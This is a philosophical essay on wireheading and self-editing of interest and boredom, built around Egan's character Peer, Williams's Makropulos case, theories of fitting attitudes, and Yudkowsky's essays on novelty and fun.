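# Wireheading and the Value of Boredom: Is It Bad to Make Oneself Endlessly Fascinated by Trivial Things?

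## The agent who cannot be bored: the case and the argument

Wireheading means getting reward or pleasure by acting on the mechanism that produces it, without achieving what that mechanism normally responds to. The best-known form uses an electrode in the brain. A broader form, attitude editing, does not require one. An attitude is a mental state, such as interest, boredom or desire, that is directed at an object. An agent edits its attitudes when it deliberately changes which objects trigger them. With enough control over its own mind, an agent could abolish its boredom or make some trivial thing fascinate it forever. Many people judge that something has gone wrong in such a life even though the person living it is delighted, and some call it objectively bad. The dispute belongs to both ethics and metaethics, the study of what value judgements are about and whether they can be true.

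The most detailed example comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). The character Peer is a Copy, software that began as a scan of a human being. He and his lover Kate have stowed away in the computing machinery of a simulated city whose capacity grows without limit, so they expect to live for ever. Peer copes with the prospect using an "exoself", a program that can rewire his simulated brain. At random intervals, usually decades apart, it gives him a new passion.

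When Kate comes looking for him, he is at a lathe, turning sugar pine from a plantation he modelled himself. The warehouse next door holds 162,329 table legs, and he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. This pursuit was chosen at random. Before it, he spent sixty-seven years on the biochemistry of the brain, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets, then read the library's higher mathematics and proved several new results in group theory. Each pursuit engrossed him while it lasted. His interest in Kate is one of the few things he has told the exoself not to change, though he has not seen her for almost ten years.

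Kate tells Peer that he takes pleasure in something that "would bore the stupidest factory robot to death". She doesn't object to artificial interests as such, since an immortal has time to fill, but she wants him to choose them more carefully, and she asks why he can't let himself grow bored with things and move on. Peer answers that no craze lasts more than a century or so, which is short compared with eternity, and that a narrower range of interests would only make him repeat himself sooner. He adds that Kate herself drifts between her sculpture and spying on the neighbours, with a decade or two of aimless depression in between. Since she could switch off her dissatisfaction, he regards it as just as deliberate and arbitrary as his contentment. He once offered a proof that he could never run out of interests, because he could contemplate the number one for a hundred years, then the number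 two, and so on, enlarging his mind whenever the numbers outgrew it. He protests that he never meant to do it, and Kate replies that he might as well.

Peer's carpentry ends after seventy-six years. For a moment, losing his love for the tools seems to him like extinction, but then the enthusiasm evaporates and he doesn't want it back. A hall full of specimen drawers forms around him, and the thought of spending decades drawing beetles nearly makes him keel over with joy before he has opened a single drawer. He hesitates and tries to make sense of the feeling, then notes that the exoself has rewired him as instructed and asks himself what more sense he needs. He is still slightly uneasy, so he invents false memories of a Victorian naturalist's life. When Kate breaks in four weeks later, those memories have vanished and he has no interest in the beetles.

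Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both used Peer to ask whether a life can be boring when nobody in it is bored. Two features of the character complicate that question. His absorptions come one after another, and he defends them partly on that ground. He also may not be one person. Farnell (2000) notes in *Attempting Immortality*, a critical study of the novel, that Peer comes to regard himself as an endless series of people joined by the faintest thread of memory. If that is right, no single person spends very long at the lathe. A cleaner case is the permanent carpenter, a version of Peer who switches off the random changes, keeps his memories, remains one person and carves table legs forever.

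### Rats, wires and the word "reward"

The idea of getting satisfaction by stimulating the brain directly has an experimental origin. In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds fitted a rat with an electrode, let it wander in an open field, and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), the insight came when he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock. He then moved to a Skinner box, in which an animal could deliver the current to itself and the experimenter could count how often it did so. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the result. According to the summary in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats would press a lever continually for nothing more than a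 brief pulse to one region of the brain.

This was a problem for the drive-reduction theory then current, which held that animals act to relieve a need or discomfort. Olds later remarked that rats bred in a laboratory had never known a need, yet they would work to turn the stimulation on. He added that by then many researchers took the stimulated regions to be the brain's counterpart of the good things in everyday life.

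Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first published in 1969 under another title, puts a person in the place of the rats. A man is found dead in a locked apartment, apparently starved, with a device called a droud still feeding current to the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven called such people "wireheads", which the Larry Niven Wiki, a fan site, defines as "current addicts". Researchers in artificial intelligence later borrowed the term for systems that tamper with their own reward signal, the number that engineers train them to increase.

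Rats that keep pressing the lever show that they want the current, but not that they like it, though the fiction assumes it feels wonderful. In the late 1980s Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues began to separate wanting from liking by watching rats' faces, since rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger that many had thought carried pleasure, stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when given sugar. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein reported the opposite pattern. Current to the lateral hypothalamus, deep in the brain, made rats eat eagerly without any sign that the food tasted better to them.

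So "reward" can refer to craving or to pleasure, and a wire might supply either without the other. Few people would defend a life of craving without enjoyment, so it makes a poor test case. The hard case is a person who enjoys what the edit has given him. Peer is such a person, since Egan says explicitly that he finds his pursuits satisfying as well as engrossing.

### What exactly the agent edits

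Discussions of wireheading often run together three changes that an agent might make to itself.

One form of wireheading produces pleasure that isn't about anything. The current gives Niven's wirehead bliss, but he has no opinion about what merits bliss, and if the wire were taken away, he would miss only the wire.

Another way to edit oneself is to attach interest to a new object. This is mainly what the exoself does to Peer. His delight is about wood, and when Kate mocks him, he appeals to the grain and the texture and expects a sculptor to understand. He has standards of workmanship and a target to reach. A person who edits himself in this way ends up with what look like reasons, and we can ask whether they are good ones. We can hardly ask that about the wirehead's bliss.

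The last is to delete boredom, the feeling of finding something tedious and wanting to do something else. Deleting it would not necessarily make anything interesting. Someone without boredom might sit through an eternity of waiting rooms with no enthusiasm but no urge to leave. Another person might delete boredom and carry on with music and friends as before, but never tire of them.

Peer can still get bored. When Kate drags him to a public meeting about a newly evolved intelligent species, he groans that he could be making table legs, and she points out that he could choose to be glad he came. He has suppressed his boredom only with the lathe and only for as long as the phase lasts, whereas the permanent carpenter will never tire of it.

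The difference matters because an objection to one of these edits may not apply to the others. If the wirehead's pleasure is bad because it isn't about anything, Peer's pleasure doesn't have that fault. If deleting boredom is bad because it removes a useful prompt to try something new, an agent can replace that prompt by having his exoself change his occupation on a timer.

### Bad for him, bad for the world, or bad of him

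To say that the permanent carpenter's life has gone wrong may mean that it goes badly for him. Whether it does depends on the correct theory of well-being, and since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) philosophers have usually sorted such theories into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants or, in many versions, what she would want if she were well informed. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, which tend to include knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The simplest forms of hedonism and desire theory imply that the carpenter's life goes well, since he is happy all day and keeps making the table legs he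 wants to make. An objective-list theorist will ask how much of an achievement a warehouse full of table legs is, and may also ask about his relationship with Kate.

A second complaint is that Peer's life makes the world worse, even if it isn't bad for anyone. Some people would say the same about destroying a great painting that nobody would ever see again. In Egan's setting, Peer can't be faulted in the usual way, for amusing himself while others need his help. When Kate presses him to choose better, he asks sarcastically whether she has famine relief in mind. Any loss to the world would have to come from the life itself, or from the absence of something better that could have taken its place.

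The complaint may also be that the carpenter has acted discreditably. A man who privately gloats over a stranger's misfortune may harm nobody and enjoy himself, yet people think less of him for it. Someone can also act admirably at her own expense, as when she wrecks her career to nurse a parent. Kate mixes these complaints. She suggests that Peer is missing something, but she also accuses him of fooling himself and failing to discriminate, which are criticisms of him that would stand even if he were missing nothing.

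### The argument

The judgement against the permanent carpenter rests on six claims.

1. Interest and boredom can fit or fail to fit their objects.
2. Trivial objects do not merit endless interest, however the agent is wired.
3. A life of misplaced absorption is worse for that.
4. The satisfactions created by the edit do not make up the loss.
5. Making the edit deliberately is discreditable.
6. These verdicts hold whatever the edited agent thinks.

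An attitude is fitting when its object merits it, as danger merits fear. Whether an attitude is fitting is separate from whether it is useful or pleasant. If a sponsor offers a large sum to anyone who finds a certain lecture gripping, being gripped becomes very useful, but the lecture is no better. Premise 1 extends the idea of fittingness to interest and boredom, so being bored or fascinated by something might be a kind of mistake.

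Premise 2 is that table legs do not merit endless fascination, however the agent is wired. The word "endless" matters because a table leg may well merit an afternoon's attention, or even a long apprenticeship. The claim is that the interest it merits is limited, while the carpenter's interest is not. "However the agent is wired" rules out the reply that whether something is interesting, like whether it is tasty, depends on the individual. Anyone who asserts the premise is committed to something like boringness, a property of an object or a life that makes boredom the right response, whether or not anybody feels bored.

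Premise 3 moves from a claim about attitudes to a claim about lives, which is a substantive step. People laugh at unfunny jokes every day and seem no worse off, so the claim must be that absorption is different, perhaps because it takes up so much of a life. The claim could mean that the life is worse for the carpenter, or only that it makes the world worse.

Premise 4 weighs this loss against the carpenter's happiness. A defender of the premise could either say that satisfactions manufactured along with the wants they satisfy count for nothing, or grant that they count but hold that the loss is greater. On the second defense, the loss in an unending life would have to keep recurring for as long as the pleasures do, because daily pleasures of any constant size would eventually outweigh a single fixed loss.

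Premise 5 concerns the act of editing. Suppose that a blow to the head leaves a man with the carpenter's exact passion. He then has the same life, including whatever is wrong with it, but he did not choose it and it does not discredit him. Peer chose his passion by instructing the exoself. This premise also depends less on the others than it may seem to, because someone who rejects the idea of misplaced interest might still think badly of Peer for leaving Kate alone for ten years.

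Premise 6 is that the faults already listed are objectively bad, meaning bad whatever the agent thinks or feels about them, before or after the change. The permanent carpenter approves of his life and may have eagerly looked forward to it before he made the edit, so he may never have had any complaint. A critic could accept the first five premises as an accurate report of what creatures with human tastes care about and still reject this one. Peer's retort to Kate, that her discontent is as arbitrary as his bliss, mainly challenges premise 6.

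## Whether boredom can be right or wrong about its object

Fear is the standard example of an attitude that can fit or fail to fit its object. Naar (2021) describes a man, Wasir, who is afraid of a dog that poses no threat to him. His fear may be intense and easy to explain, but it doesn't fit the dog. Many philosophers of emotion understand fittingness by analogy with true belief. Just as a belief is true when it matches the world, fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. Naar accepts that fear can be fitting but disputes the analogy.

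Whether an attitude fits its object also depends on how much of it there is. A wasp in the kitchen merits some caution, but moving house because of it would be an overreaction. Premise 2 requires interest to work the same way, since it implies that a table leg can merit an afternoon's attention but not an eternity of it. It also requires fit to depend on how long an attitude lasts as well as how strong it is. Grief provides some support for this, since most people would think a week too short to mourn a parent and twenty years too long to mourn a hamster.

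If premise 1 is right, the interesting is what merits interest, just as the fearsome is what merits fear. Boredom must then be about something. A mood like depression affects a person's whole experience, so it can hardly be a mistake about one particular thing. The History of Emotions Blog's *Itchy Feet* (2017) uses Dorothea's boredom in George Eliot's *Middlemarch* to argue that boredom sometimes has a particular target, as fear does. Feelings such as restlessness aren't directed at the boring thing, so something else must connect the boredom to it. This could be an appraisal, such as the judgment that a sermon is going nowhere, and an appraisal can be wrong.

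Premise 1 concerns what merits boredom, so it can be true even if different things cause boredom in different people. An article in *Philosophy Now* notes that women in similar circumstances don't all react the same way, and suggests that boredom may therefore be subjective, but this variation is only in what causes boredom. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson also distinguish causing a response from meriting it in their book *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023). According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that a thing is funny or fearsome when amusement or fear is the correct response to it, whether or not it produces that response. For example, a good joke can fail to amuse a tired audience.

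People criticise boredom as if it could be mistaken. Yacek and Gary (2022), in *The uses and abuses of boredom in the classroom*, argue that bored students tend to see their lessons in ways that stop them from grasping the value of difficult material. Boredom can also be the right response, as it is to the works Elpidorou and Gibson discuss in *Really Boring Art*, which succeed only if they bore their audience. Such works complicate the case against the carpenter. A film may merit boredom and still be worth watching, so even proving that table legs are boring wouldn't show that nobody should spend time on them.

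### Reasons of the wrong kind

Suppose that an evil demon will torture us unless we admire him. *Fittingness and Well-Being* (Hooker, 2024) uses this example, which has a long history in the literature. Admiring the demon would be useful, as being gripped by the sponsored lecture would be, but that wouldn't make him admirable. Philosophers call the threat a reason of the wrong kind. This is a problem for anyone who defines the admirable as whatever we have reason to admire, since the threat seems to give us an excellent reason to admire the demon. The definition works only if it is limited to reasons of the right kind, and philosophers disagree about how to identify those.

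Like the demon's threat, the benefits of Peer's edit are reasons to want an attitude, not reasons to think its object deserves it. The exoself gives Peer decades of joy and a way to face eternity by making him fascinated with table legs. He would have had exactly the same benefits if it had picked bottle caps, so they aren't evidence that table legs in particular deserve his fascination.

Most people can't become fascinated by something just because the fascination would benefit them. They have to do it indirectly, through practice or by spending time with enthusiasts. Some philosophers treat this difficulty as a sign that the benefit is the wrong kind of reason for fascination. Peer's exoself removes the difficulty by letting him choose to be fascinated, but it doesn't turn the wrong kind of reason into the right kind. If someone asks the carpenter what is so interesting about a table leg,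 he will talk about the grain of the wood, and it would be odd for him to answer that the interest keeps him cheerful.

Kate faces a similar restriction. In a 2000 paper that Yao calls "now-canonical" in *The Good Fit* (2023), D'Arms and Jacobson warned against the "moralistic fallacy" of inferring that an emotion doesn't fit its object from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it. A racist joke may be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. Likewise, Kate can't show that table legs are boring by pointing out that Peer neglects her. Nor can she appeal to what an admirable person would find dull. D'Arms and Jacobson deny that virtue is a standard of fit, since virtuous people don't fear everything fearsome. Yao argues that some moral assessments of emotion escape the fallacy, but the complaint about neglect is unlikely to be one of them, since Peer would have neglected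 Kate just as badly if great music had fascinated him instead.

### The Makropulos case

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that boredom can be a response to something real, in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Karel Čapek play that Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. Her father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tested an elixir of life on her. She has been 42 for three hundred years and must take the elixir again to live another three hundred. Everything now leaves her cold, and singing and silence are the same to her, so she refuses the elixir and dies.

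Williams's explanation starts from what gives a person a reason to go on living. Some desires are conditional on being alive. Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* gives the example of a person who wants to go on wearing youthful clothes if she reaches her nineties, which gives her no reason to live that long. Other desires, such as the desire to bring up a child, do give her a reason to stay alive. Williams calls these desires categorical because they can settle whether she goes on living, and so can't depend on the assumption that she will. A person's categorical desires largely make up what he calls her character.

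He then sets two requirements for wanting to live for ever. The person who lives for ever must be me, and the life must be suitably related to the aims I have now. If my character stays the same, only certain sorts of experience will make sense to me, and in an endless life I will eventually have had them all. This happened to Elina, who by the age of 342 had been through every kind of experience that could mean anything to a woman with her character. If my character keeps changing instead, fresh desires will keep boredom away, but Williams thinks I can't rationally look forward to such a life, because when I choose it I don't have those future desires, and nothing connects them to the desires I do have.

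Williams attributes Elina's boredom to her having a definite character at all, not to unlucky surroundings. If her experiences had continued to vary while her character stayed fixed, he argues, they could only have happened to her without really affecting her. In his view, everyone who lived long enough would therefore become bored.

Gorman shows how much this conclusion depends on arithmetic. If a person can pursue only finitely many categorical desires, and each runs out in a finite time, then she will exhaust them all in a finite time and have an eternity left over. Both assumptions are open to doubt, and Egan's character Peer has a way to avoid each. His plan to contemplate the number one, then two, and so on gives him infinitely many pursuits, though each is finite. The permanent carpenter has one pursuit that never runs out. If the edits work, neither will end up bored like Elina.

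Williams's description of Elina's boredom matters most for premise 1. He calls it "almost perceptual in character" and says that it responds to the poverty of one's relation to the environment. Perceptions can be accurate or inaccurate, so this comes close to saying that boredom can be right, though it would be right about that relation rather than about an object. David Beglin, in *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something*, contrasts Elina's boredom with that of someone waiting for an appointment with a dead phone and nobody to talk to. The person waiting really has nothing to do, whereas Elina's world still contains plenty of value that she has lost the ability to engage with. On this reading, Williams isn't claiming that singing is boring, and his argument doesn't directly support the claim that table legs are boring.

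### Taking the boredom away

Williams also considered the solution that Peer adopts. He thought an immortal would need something to do that was "at every moment utterly absorbing", and that nothing could guarantee this for a person who kept a character. The remaining option is to remove the immortal's boredom without changing his circumstances. Williams answers, in a passage that Beglin quotes, that "not being bored can be a sign of not noticing, or not reflecting, enough". One could keep an immortal content by "stripping off from him consciousness that would have brought discontent", meaning the awareness of other times, interests and possibilities. That would make him less aware of his circumstances without improving them.

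The answer works well against an edit that keeps the carpenter happy by wiping his memory each evening, because he would be content only through not knowing how many table legs he had already made. But the permanent carpenter keeps his memories. He can recall the comic operas and the theorems in group theory, and could probably explain what was good about them, but he doesn't care to go back to them.

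A defender of Williams can reply that noticing takes more than having information. Williams himself mentions failures to appreciate, and perhaps the carpenter remembers opera as someone who has lost his sense of smell remembers roses. This is a plausible account of what might be wrong with him, but it assumes that opera has a worth his feelings ought to respond to, and that table legs have less. Someone who doubts premise 1 will doubt exactly this, so the passage explains what the premise would mean for the carpenter without giving the doubter a reason to accept it.

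The philosopher Connie Rosati draws the opposite lesson from our ability to imagine other possibilities. As Beglin reports, she thinks we can escape boredom by reimagining our lives, so an immortal with a good imagination has less to fear from it. Beglin defends Williams by arguing that too many commitments dilute one another, much as you would doubt that I was your close friend if you learned that I had six hundred others. He adds, following Samuel Scheffler, that a commitment gets part of its significance from the things a mortal person will never have time for. Beglin thinks an immortal would probably lose this significance, and her life could no longer stand for something as a mortal life can.

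The carpenter, who has one commitment and will never dilute it, is an awkward case for Beglin. If the carpenter's edit is permanent, he has given up everything else as surely as someone with a short life would, without having to die. If something is still wrong with his life, it probably has more to do with what he chose than with how long he lives.

### Williams's critics

Most replies to Williams deny that an endless life must be boring. John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, whose argument Beglin reports, suspect that people who expect boredom are imagining a world with a limited stock of valuable experiences. They argue that we can always make more art and investigate more theoretical questions, and that many pleasures, such as coffee on a cold morning, bear repetition. Beglin replies that Williams worried we would lose our ability to engage with what is valuable, not that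 the world would run out of it, so a longer list of good things doesn't address his worry.

Fischer has also asked why an immortal life should need protection from boredom when people with mortal lives endure a good deal of it. Gorman answers by distinguishing two kinds of boredom. Pursuing a project for a long time may be tedious, but Williams is concerned with having no projects at all, which would be intolerable. On Gorman's account, boredom is an emotional reaction to the absence of categorical desires and not just the absence itself, since a sleeper who had never formed any would lack them without being bored. Gorman also accepts a weaker conclusion than Williams's, that some people might have the right psychology to enjoy an endless life but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Peer doesn't have to bet, because he can give himself the psychology he needs.

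Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa, in *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009), distinguish boredom with a particular situation from habitual boredom, which persists across situations. They argue that repetition doesn't have to produce habitual boredom, so Williams's conclusion wouldn't follow even if a person's character never changed. Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, reject this reply and offer another. They think Williams overlooked curiosity, a basic feature of human life. A curious person can keep the same character for ever and still find new things to care about, since wanting to find things out is part of her character. She has little in common with the permanent carpenter, whose edit has fixed him to a single object and removed any need to look elsewhere.

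None of these critics denies that boredom can be fitting. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin even seem to need something like premise 1, because the supply of worthwhile activities would hardly matter if all activities equally merited endless interest.

Tanyi and Karlander also explain why Williams wouldn't accept brain surgery as a solution to an immortal's problem. They draw on his later theory of reasons, according to which a person has reason to pursue only what she already cares about or could come to care about through sound deliberation. Hypnosis and religious conversion don't count as deliberation, so Saul, on the road to Damascus, had no reason to look forward to the life of Paul. The exoself looks more like surgery than deliberation. Peer could say that he already wants to have new desires, whatever they turn out to be, but Williams also requires that the immortal be able to see how the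 future desires could be hers, given her character. Peer may feel some pressure to meet this requirement when he finds himself in love with beetles, since he invents a naturalist's childhood to go with them.

But this is an objection to choosing the edit in advance. Once the edit has happened, the carpenter wants to make more table legs, and that desire gives him a reason to live. By Williams's standards, his relation to the lathe is then not a poor one. Williams hasn't explained why the carpenter's interest would be a mistake about table legs.

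### Boredom as a signal

Elpidorou (2018), in *The bored mind is a guiding mind*, argues that boredom makes people aware that their situation is unsatisfactory and moves them to pursue a new goal. His later paper *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement* defines boredom by this role, just as we might define a chair as something made for sitting on, whatever its material. On this definition, any state that played the role would be boredom, even in an animal or a machine.

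Elpidorou thinks people need "satisfactory cognitive engagement". This means that a person can pay attention to what she is doing and finds the mental effort of continuing acceptable, given what else she could be doing. When she wants such engagement and can't get it, she becomes bored. A task can therefore become boring because a better option has turned up, even if the task hasn't changed. Boredom then pushes her to do something different, but nothing in particular. She might leave, or she might stay and turn the task into a game. Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025), in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, compare boredom to the signals that help keep the body in balance, and treat it as one sign among many that a person is making poor use of her mental resources.

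On the simplest functional view, boredom signals that another activity would serve one's goals better. This signal can be false. A medical student may be bored by anatomy even though nothing else she could do that evening would bring her closer to being a doctor. Outside influences can also distort the signal. Harvey London and Lenore Monello gave people a twenty-minute task in a room with a rigged clock. Those who saw the clock advance only ten minutes reported more boredom than those who saw it advance thirty. Since the task and its real length were the same for both groups, it is hard to believe that the task merited more boredom in one group than in the other.

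The student is wrong about how anatomy compares with her other options, given what she wants. A student with different goals might be equally bored by the same textbook and be right, so these errors don't have to be about the object.

Elpidorou's version makes it even harder for boredom to be mistaken. He argues that the appraisals that lead to boredom need not track any objective feature of the situation. Repetitive work bores some people and not others, and repetition can even add meaning, as it does in religious ritual and comedy. If a person finds the demands of paying attention unacceptable, then they are unacceptable to her, and there seems to be nothing further for her to be wrong about. Boredom can still malfunction, though. Someone who can't sustain attention on anything will stay bored wherever she goes, so her boredom never serves its function.

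Yet Elpidorou also says that people may find a situation boring "even though they should not". His example is a student whose boredom keeps her from academic work that is important to her. Her boredom is harmful, but so is failing to admire the demon, and the harm doesn't show that the work is interesting. A better way to defend premise 1 starts from one of his causes of malfunction, inappropriate expectations about the value of a situation. If such expectations can be inappropriate, there must be some value that people can be wrong about. He doesn't say whether this is value for the person or some other kind, and the carpenter's case depends on which it is.

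The functional view gives a good reason not to trust boredom as evidence. As Elpidorou notes in *The Moral Significance of Boredom*, with enough repetition nearly anything can bore us, including the people and activities dearest to us. A man who grows bored with his oldest friend doesn't usually conclude that the friend has become less worth knowing. If boredom exists to keep people from getting stuck, we should expect repetition to cause it whether or not the object still deserves attention. So Kate can't settle the argument by saying that anyone else would be bored by the 162,329th table leg, because they might also be bored by the 162,329th string quartet.

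Peer may still have made a mistake by the standard of his own goals. He told the exoself to leave his interest in Kate alone, and then suppressed the boredom that might have led him to go and see her. If he could still get bored, he might have noticed after a few years that his work at the lathe was keeping him from something he cared about. But he could correct this mistake by editing himself further. If he deleted his interest in Kate and in everything else except table legs, no other activity would serve his goals better, and his lack of boredom would be accurate. This is awkward for anyone who wants to criticise the carpenter on functional grounds, because the criticism gets weaker as the edit becomes more extreme.

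Fear has a function too, and it can still fit danger. But what is dangerous depends partly on the person. A deep pool is dangerous to someone who can't swim. If he takes a sedative, he will stop being afraid but the pool will be just as dangerous, so his calm is a mistake. If he learns to swim, the danger to him largely disappears and his calm becomes fitting. Premise 1 is compatible with thinking of the exoself as like the sedative or like the swimming lessons. If being interesting means suiting a particular agent, Peer's edit is like learning to swim, and he is right to be fascinated. The edit is like the sedative only if table legs merit limited interest and that limit stays the same when Peer changes.

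## What could make an object boring in itself

According to premise 2, a table leg merits only limited interest, and rewiring Peer doesn't raise the limit. To judge that claim, we need to know what sets the limit. It can't be how people feel about table legs, since the exoself changes those feelings. Whatever sets it ought to allow more interest in group theory than in carpentry. Most proposals come from people who were thinking about very long lives or machines that learn, and most tie interest to learning.

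### The lessons in a table leg

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) finds the passage about Peer carving table legs in his workshop the most horrifying in *Permutation City*. Yudkowsky could see himself carving one leg if he learned something non-obvious from it, but Peer learns nothing from leg 162,329 that he didn't already know from the previous 162,328. Yudkowsky thinks that if Peer is going to make himself love this, he might as well make himself love tic-tac-toe, or lie on a pillow as a limbless blob having orgasms.

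His own account of fun starts with the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen one can learn a lot from it, including the idea of an operator, a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest almost undisturbed. A second scrambled cube may still be hard, but the shock of seeing something so strange won't come back, and a larger cube will probably teach less than the first one did. "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun," he writes. A deep insight makes many problems easier at once, so solving one of them uses up some of the fun in the others.

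On this account, an object becomes boring to a mind that has learned what it can from it. There is little to learn from a table leg, and much the same things to learn from every other one. Premise 2 requires this kind of limit because the exoself doesn't affect it. The exoself changed Peer's enthusiasm for table legs, but not what he could learn from them.

Yudkowsky also raises an awkward consequence of this account. Clever minds learn faster, so they should run out of fun sooner, while chimpanzees can happily spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore us. He jokingly suggests that Peer should make himself so stupid and bad at generalising that every table leg is a new challenge. His serious answer is that problems are fun when they are hard enough to teach us something but not too hard to learn from. As a mind improves, some problems become too easy for it, but others come within its reach,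 as the Rubik's Cube is within ours but not a chimpanzee's. He expects more problems to come within reach than to become too easy.

That expectation fails if deep insights run out. An immortal might then be left with trivial discoveries, such as that 845 times 109 is 92,105. Yudkowsky's reply uses the Busy Beaver problem, which concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a fixed table of rules. The problem is to find the largest number of steps a machine with N states can run before it halts, leaving aside machines that never halt. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2008 mathematicians believed, but had not proved, that the answer for five states was 47,176,870. An online collaboration proved it in 2024.

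No single program can compute the whole sequence. If one could, it could also tell whether any given machine ever halts, by running it for the most steps that any halting machine of its size takes and checking whether it was still going. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Yudkowsky infers that the record-holding machines must keep behaving in new ways that no summary of the earlier ones covers. With infinite time and computing power, someone could keep learning from them forever. He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

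One commenter on *Complex Novelty* couldn't see why the nth irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than the nth table leg, and another asked what use it would be to solve the Busy Beaver problem for 254 states. They have a point, because the proof guarantees that the answers will be new but not that they will be worth knowing. Mitchell Porter raised the same worry in a 1997 message to a transhumanist mailing list, quoted by Bostrom (1997) in *Infinite boredom?*. There are infinitely many numbers and facts about them, Porter wrote, but perhaps only finitely many of those facts are interesting. Or the interesting ones may become so rare that the surprises no longer make up for the eons of dull work between them. Peer's old plan to contemplate the number one, then two, and so on seems especially open to this objection.

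Even if the Busy Beaver argument works, it shows only that an immortal would always have something better to do, not that table legs are boring. A commenter pointed out that the exoself picked carpentry for Peer at random, not because he had run out of other things to do. The argument does answer one of Peer's replies to Kate, that a narrower range of interests would only make him repeat himself sooner. If there are endless insights to find, he could leave out table legs and still never repeat himself.

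### Breathing, bowling and strawberries

Breathing teaches us nothing, and nobody thinks we ought to be bored with it. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value, but it exempts two kinds of repetition from boredom. The first is low-level repetition that we can't avoid and that supports everything else we do, like breathing or cell division. The second, like thinking, is so high-level that it leaves room for an immense range of particular activities, and is closely tied to who we are or what we value.

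Yudkowsky's example of the high level is a conscious version of Deep Blue, the chess computer. It meets new opponents and finds every game different. Then it becomes able to watch its own program run, and sees the same position evaluator and sorting routine at work in every move. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a pity if this spoiled chess for it, and that we should look for novelty at the middle level, that of the games themselves. Playing one stage of *Super Mario Brothers* forever is repetitive at that level, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time.

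The difficulty is that we can describe the same activity at different levels. "Turning a leg on a lathe" describes 162,329 repetitions, but "working with wood" also covers violins. No two planks have the same grain. The carpenter will say that this matters, while Yudkowsky will probably say that it matters about as much as the colour of the pixels. To settle the disagreement, Yudkowsky has to fall back on whether the carpenter can learn anything from the difference. The levels then add little to that test, apart from granting the exemptions. The carpenter's work is bound up with his identity and values, but it doesn't leave room for an immense range of other activities, so a violin maker would have a better case for an exemption.

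A commenter proposed a simpler exemption for anything we do only as a means to something else. Players don't tire of making Mario jump, because they are trying to get somewhere. The exemption would also cover a joiner who turns table legs for a living. When Yudkowsky offered to carve a single leg, a reader asked, "Not even four, so that you could then make a table?" The exemption would allow those four. But it doesn't excuse Peer, because he is trying to reach two hundred thousand legs, not to make furniture with them.

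Yudkowsky argues that the usefulness of exploring is only part of why novelty matters. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it puts a lot of effort into looking for better methods, but it searches less as it finds fewer improvements, and eventually it just repeats the best method it has found. It never gets bored, and by its own standards it loses nothing. Humans evolved a taste for novelty because exploring helped their ancestors, but they now want novelty for its own sake, just as they want sex even when they use birth control.

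The functional criticism of the carpenter lost its force once he had deleted every goal that table legs didn't serve. If humans value novelty for itself, his life still lacks something valuable, whether or not he has any use for it. But this is a human standard. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are never bored as long as the pixels change shade slightly, and he calls their civilisation "human::boring", programmer's notation for "boring by the human definition". He also admits that a species with a stricter definition might look at one day in one human life and ignore the rest of humanity. His standard doesn't change when Peer does, as premise 2 requires, but he doesn't claim that every intelligent being must share it.

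Some readers doubted that even humans share Yudkowsky's concept of boredom. One asked whether it was only his own, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car for the status rather than for anything it teaches them. Another contrasted people who must have the latest *Final Fantasy* with people who love playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times. He added that ever more complex fun would use a lot of energy, and asked whether the *Mario Kart* players shouldn't get half the available energy, to enjoy for longer.

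Many of these people are still learning. A *Mario Kart* player cuts a tenth of a second off a lap, and her opponents don't always race the same way. But it would be dogmatic to insist that everyone is learning something. Suppose a woman stopped improving at bowling ten years ago but still goes every Thursday. She may no longer find it fascinating, but she enjoys it, and she doesn't seem to be making a mistake about bowling. The learning standard looks more plausible as a limit on fascination, which is what the carpenter feels, than as a limit on enjoyment.

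Interest can also recover. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suggested that eating strawberries every six months might not be quite as good as the first time, but needn't keep getting worse. This creates a problem for premise 2 as it stands. An immortal who spent one pleasant afternoon every ten years turning a table leg would spend infinitely many hours on it, yet none of those afternoons seems wrong. So if table legs merit limited interest, the limit should apply to the share of a life they take up rather than the total hours. The permanent carpenter, who does nothing else, exceeds any sensible share.

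The most ingenious defence of the workshop came from a reader who imagined that the carpenter has a complete theory of table legs. The theory holds until the 89,402nd leg, when he finds something unexpected, perhaps "icky things" crawling in the wood. He must then revise the theory to account for them and test its new predictions. He had a small but real chance of such a result, perhaps one in 162,329.

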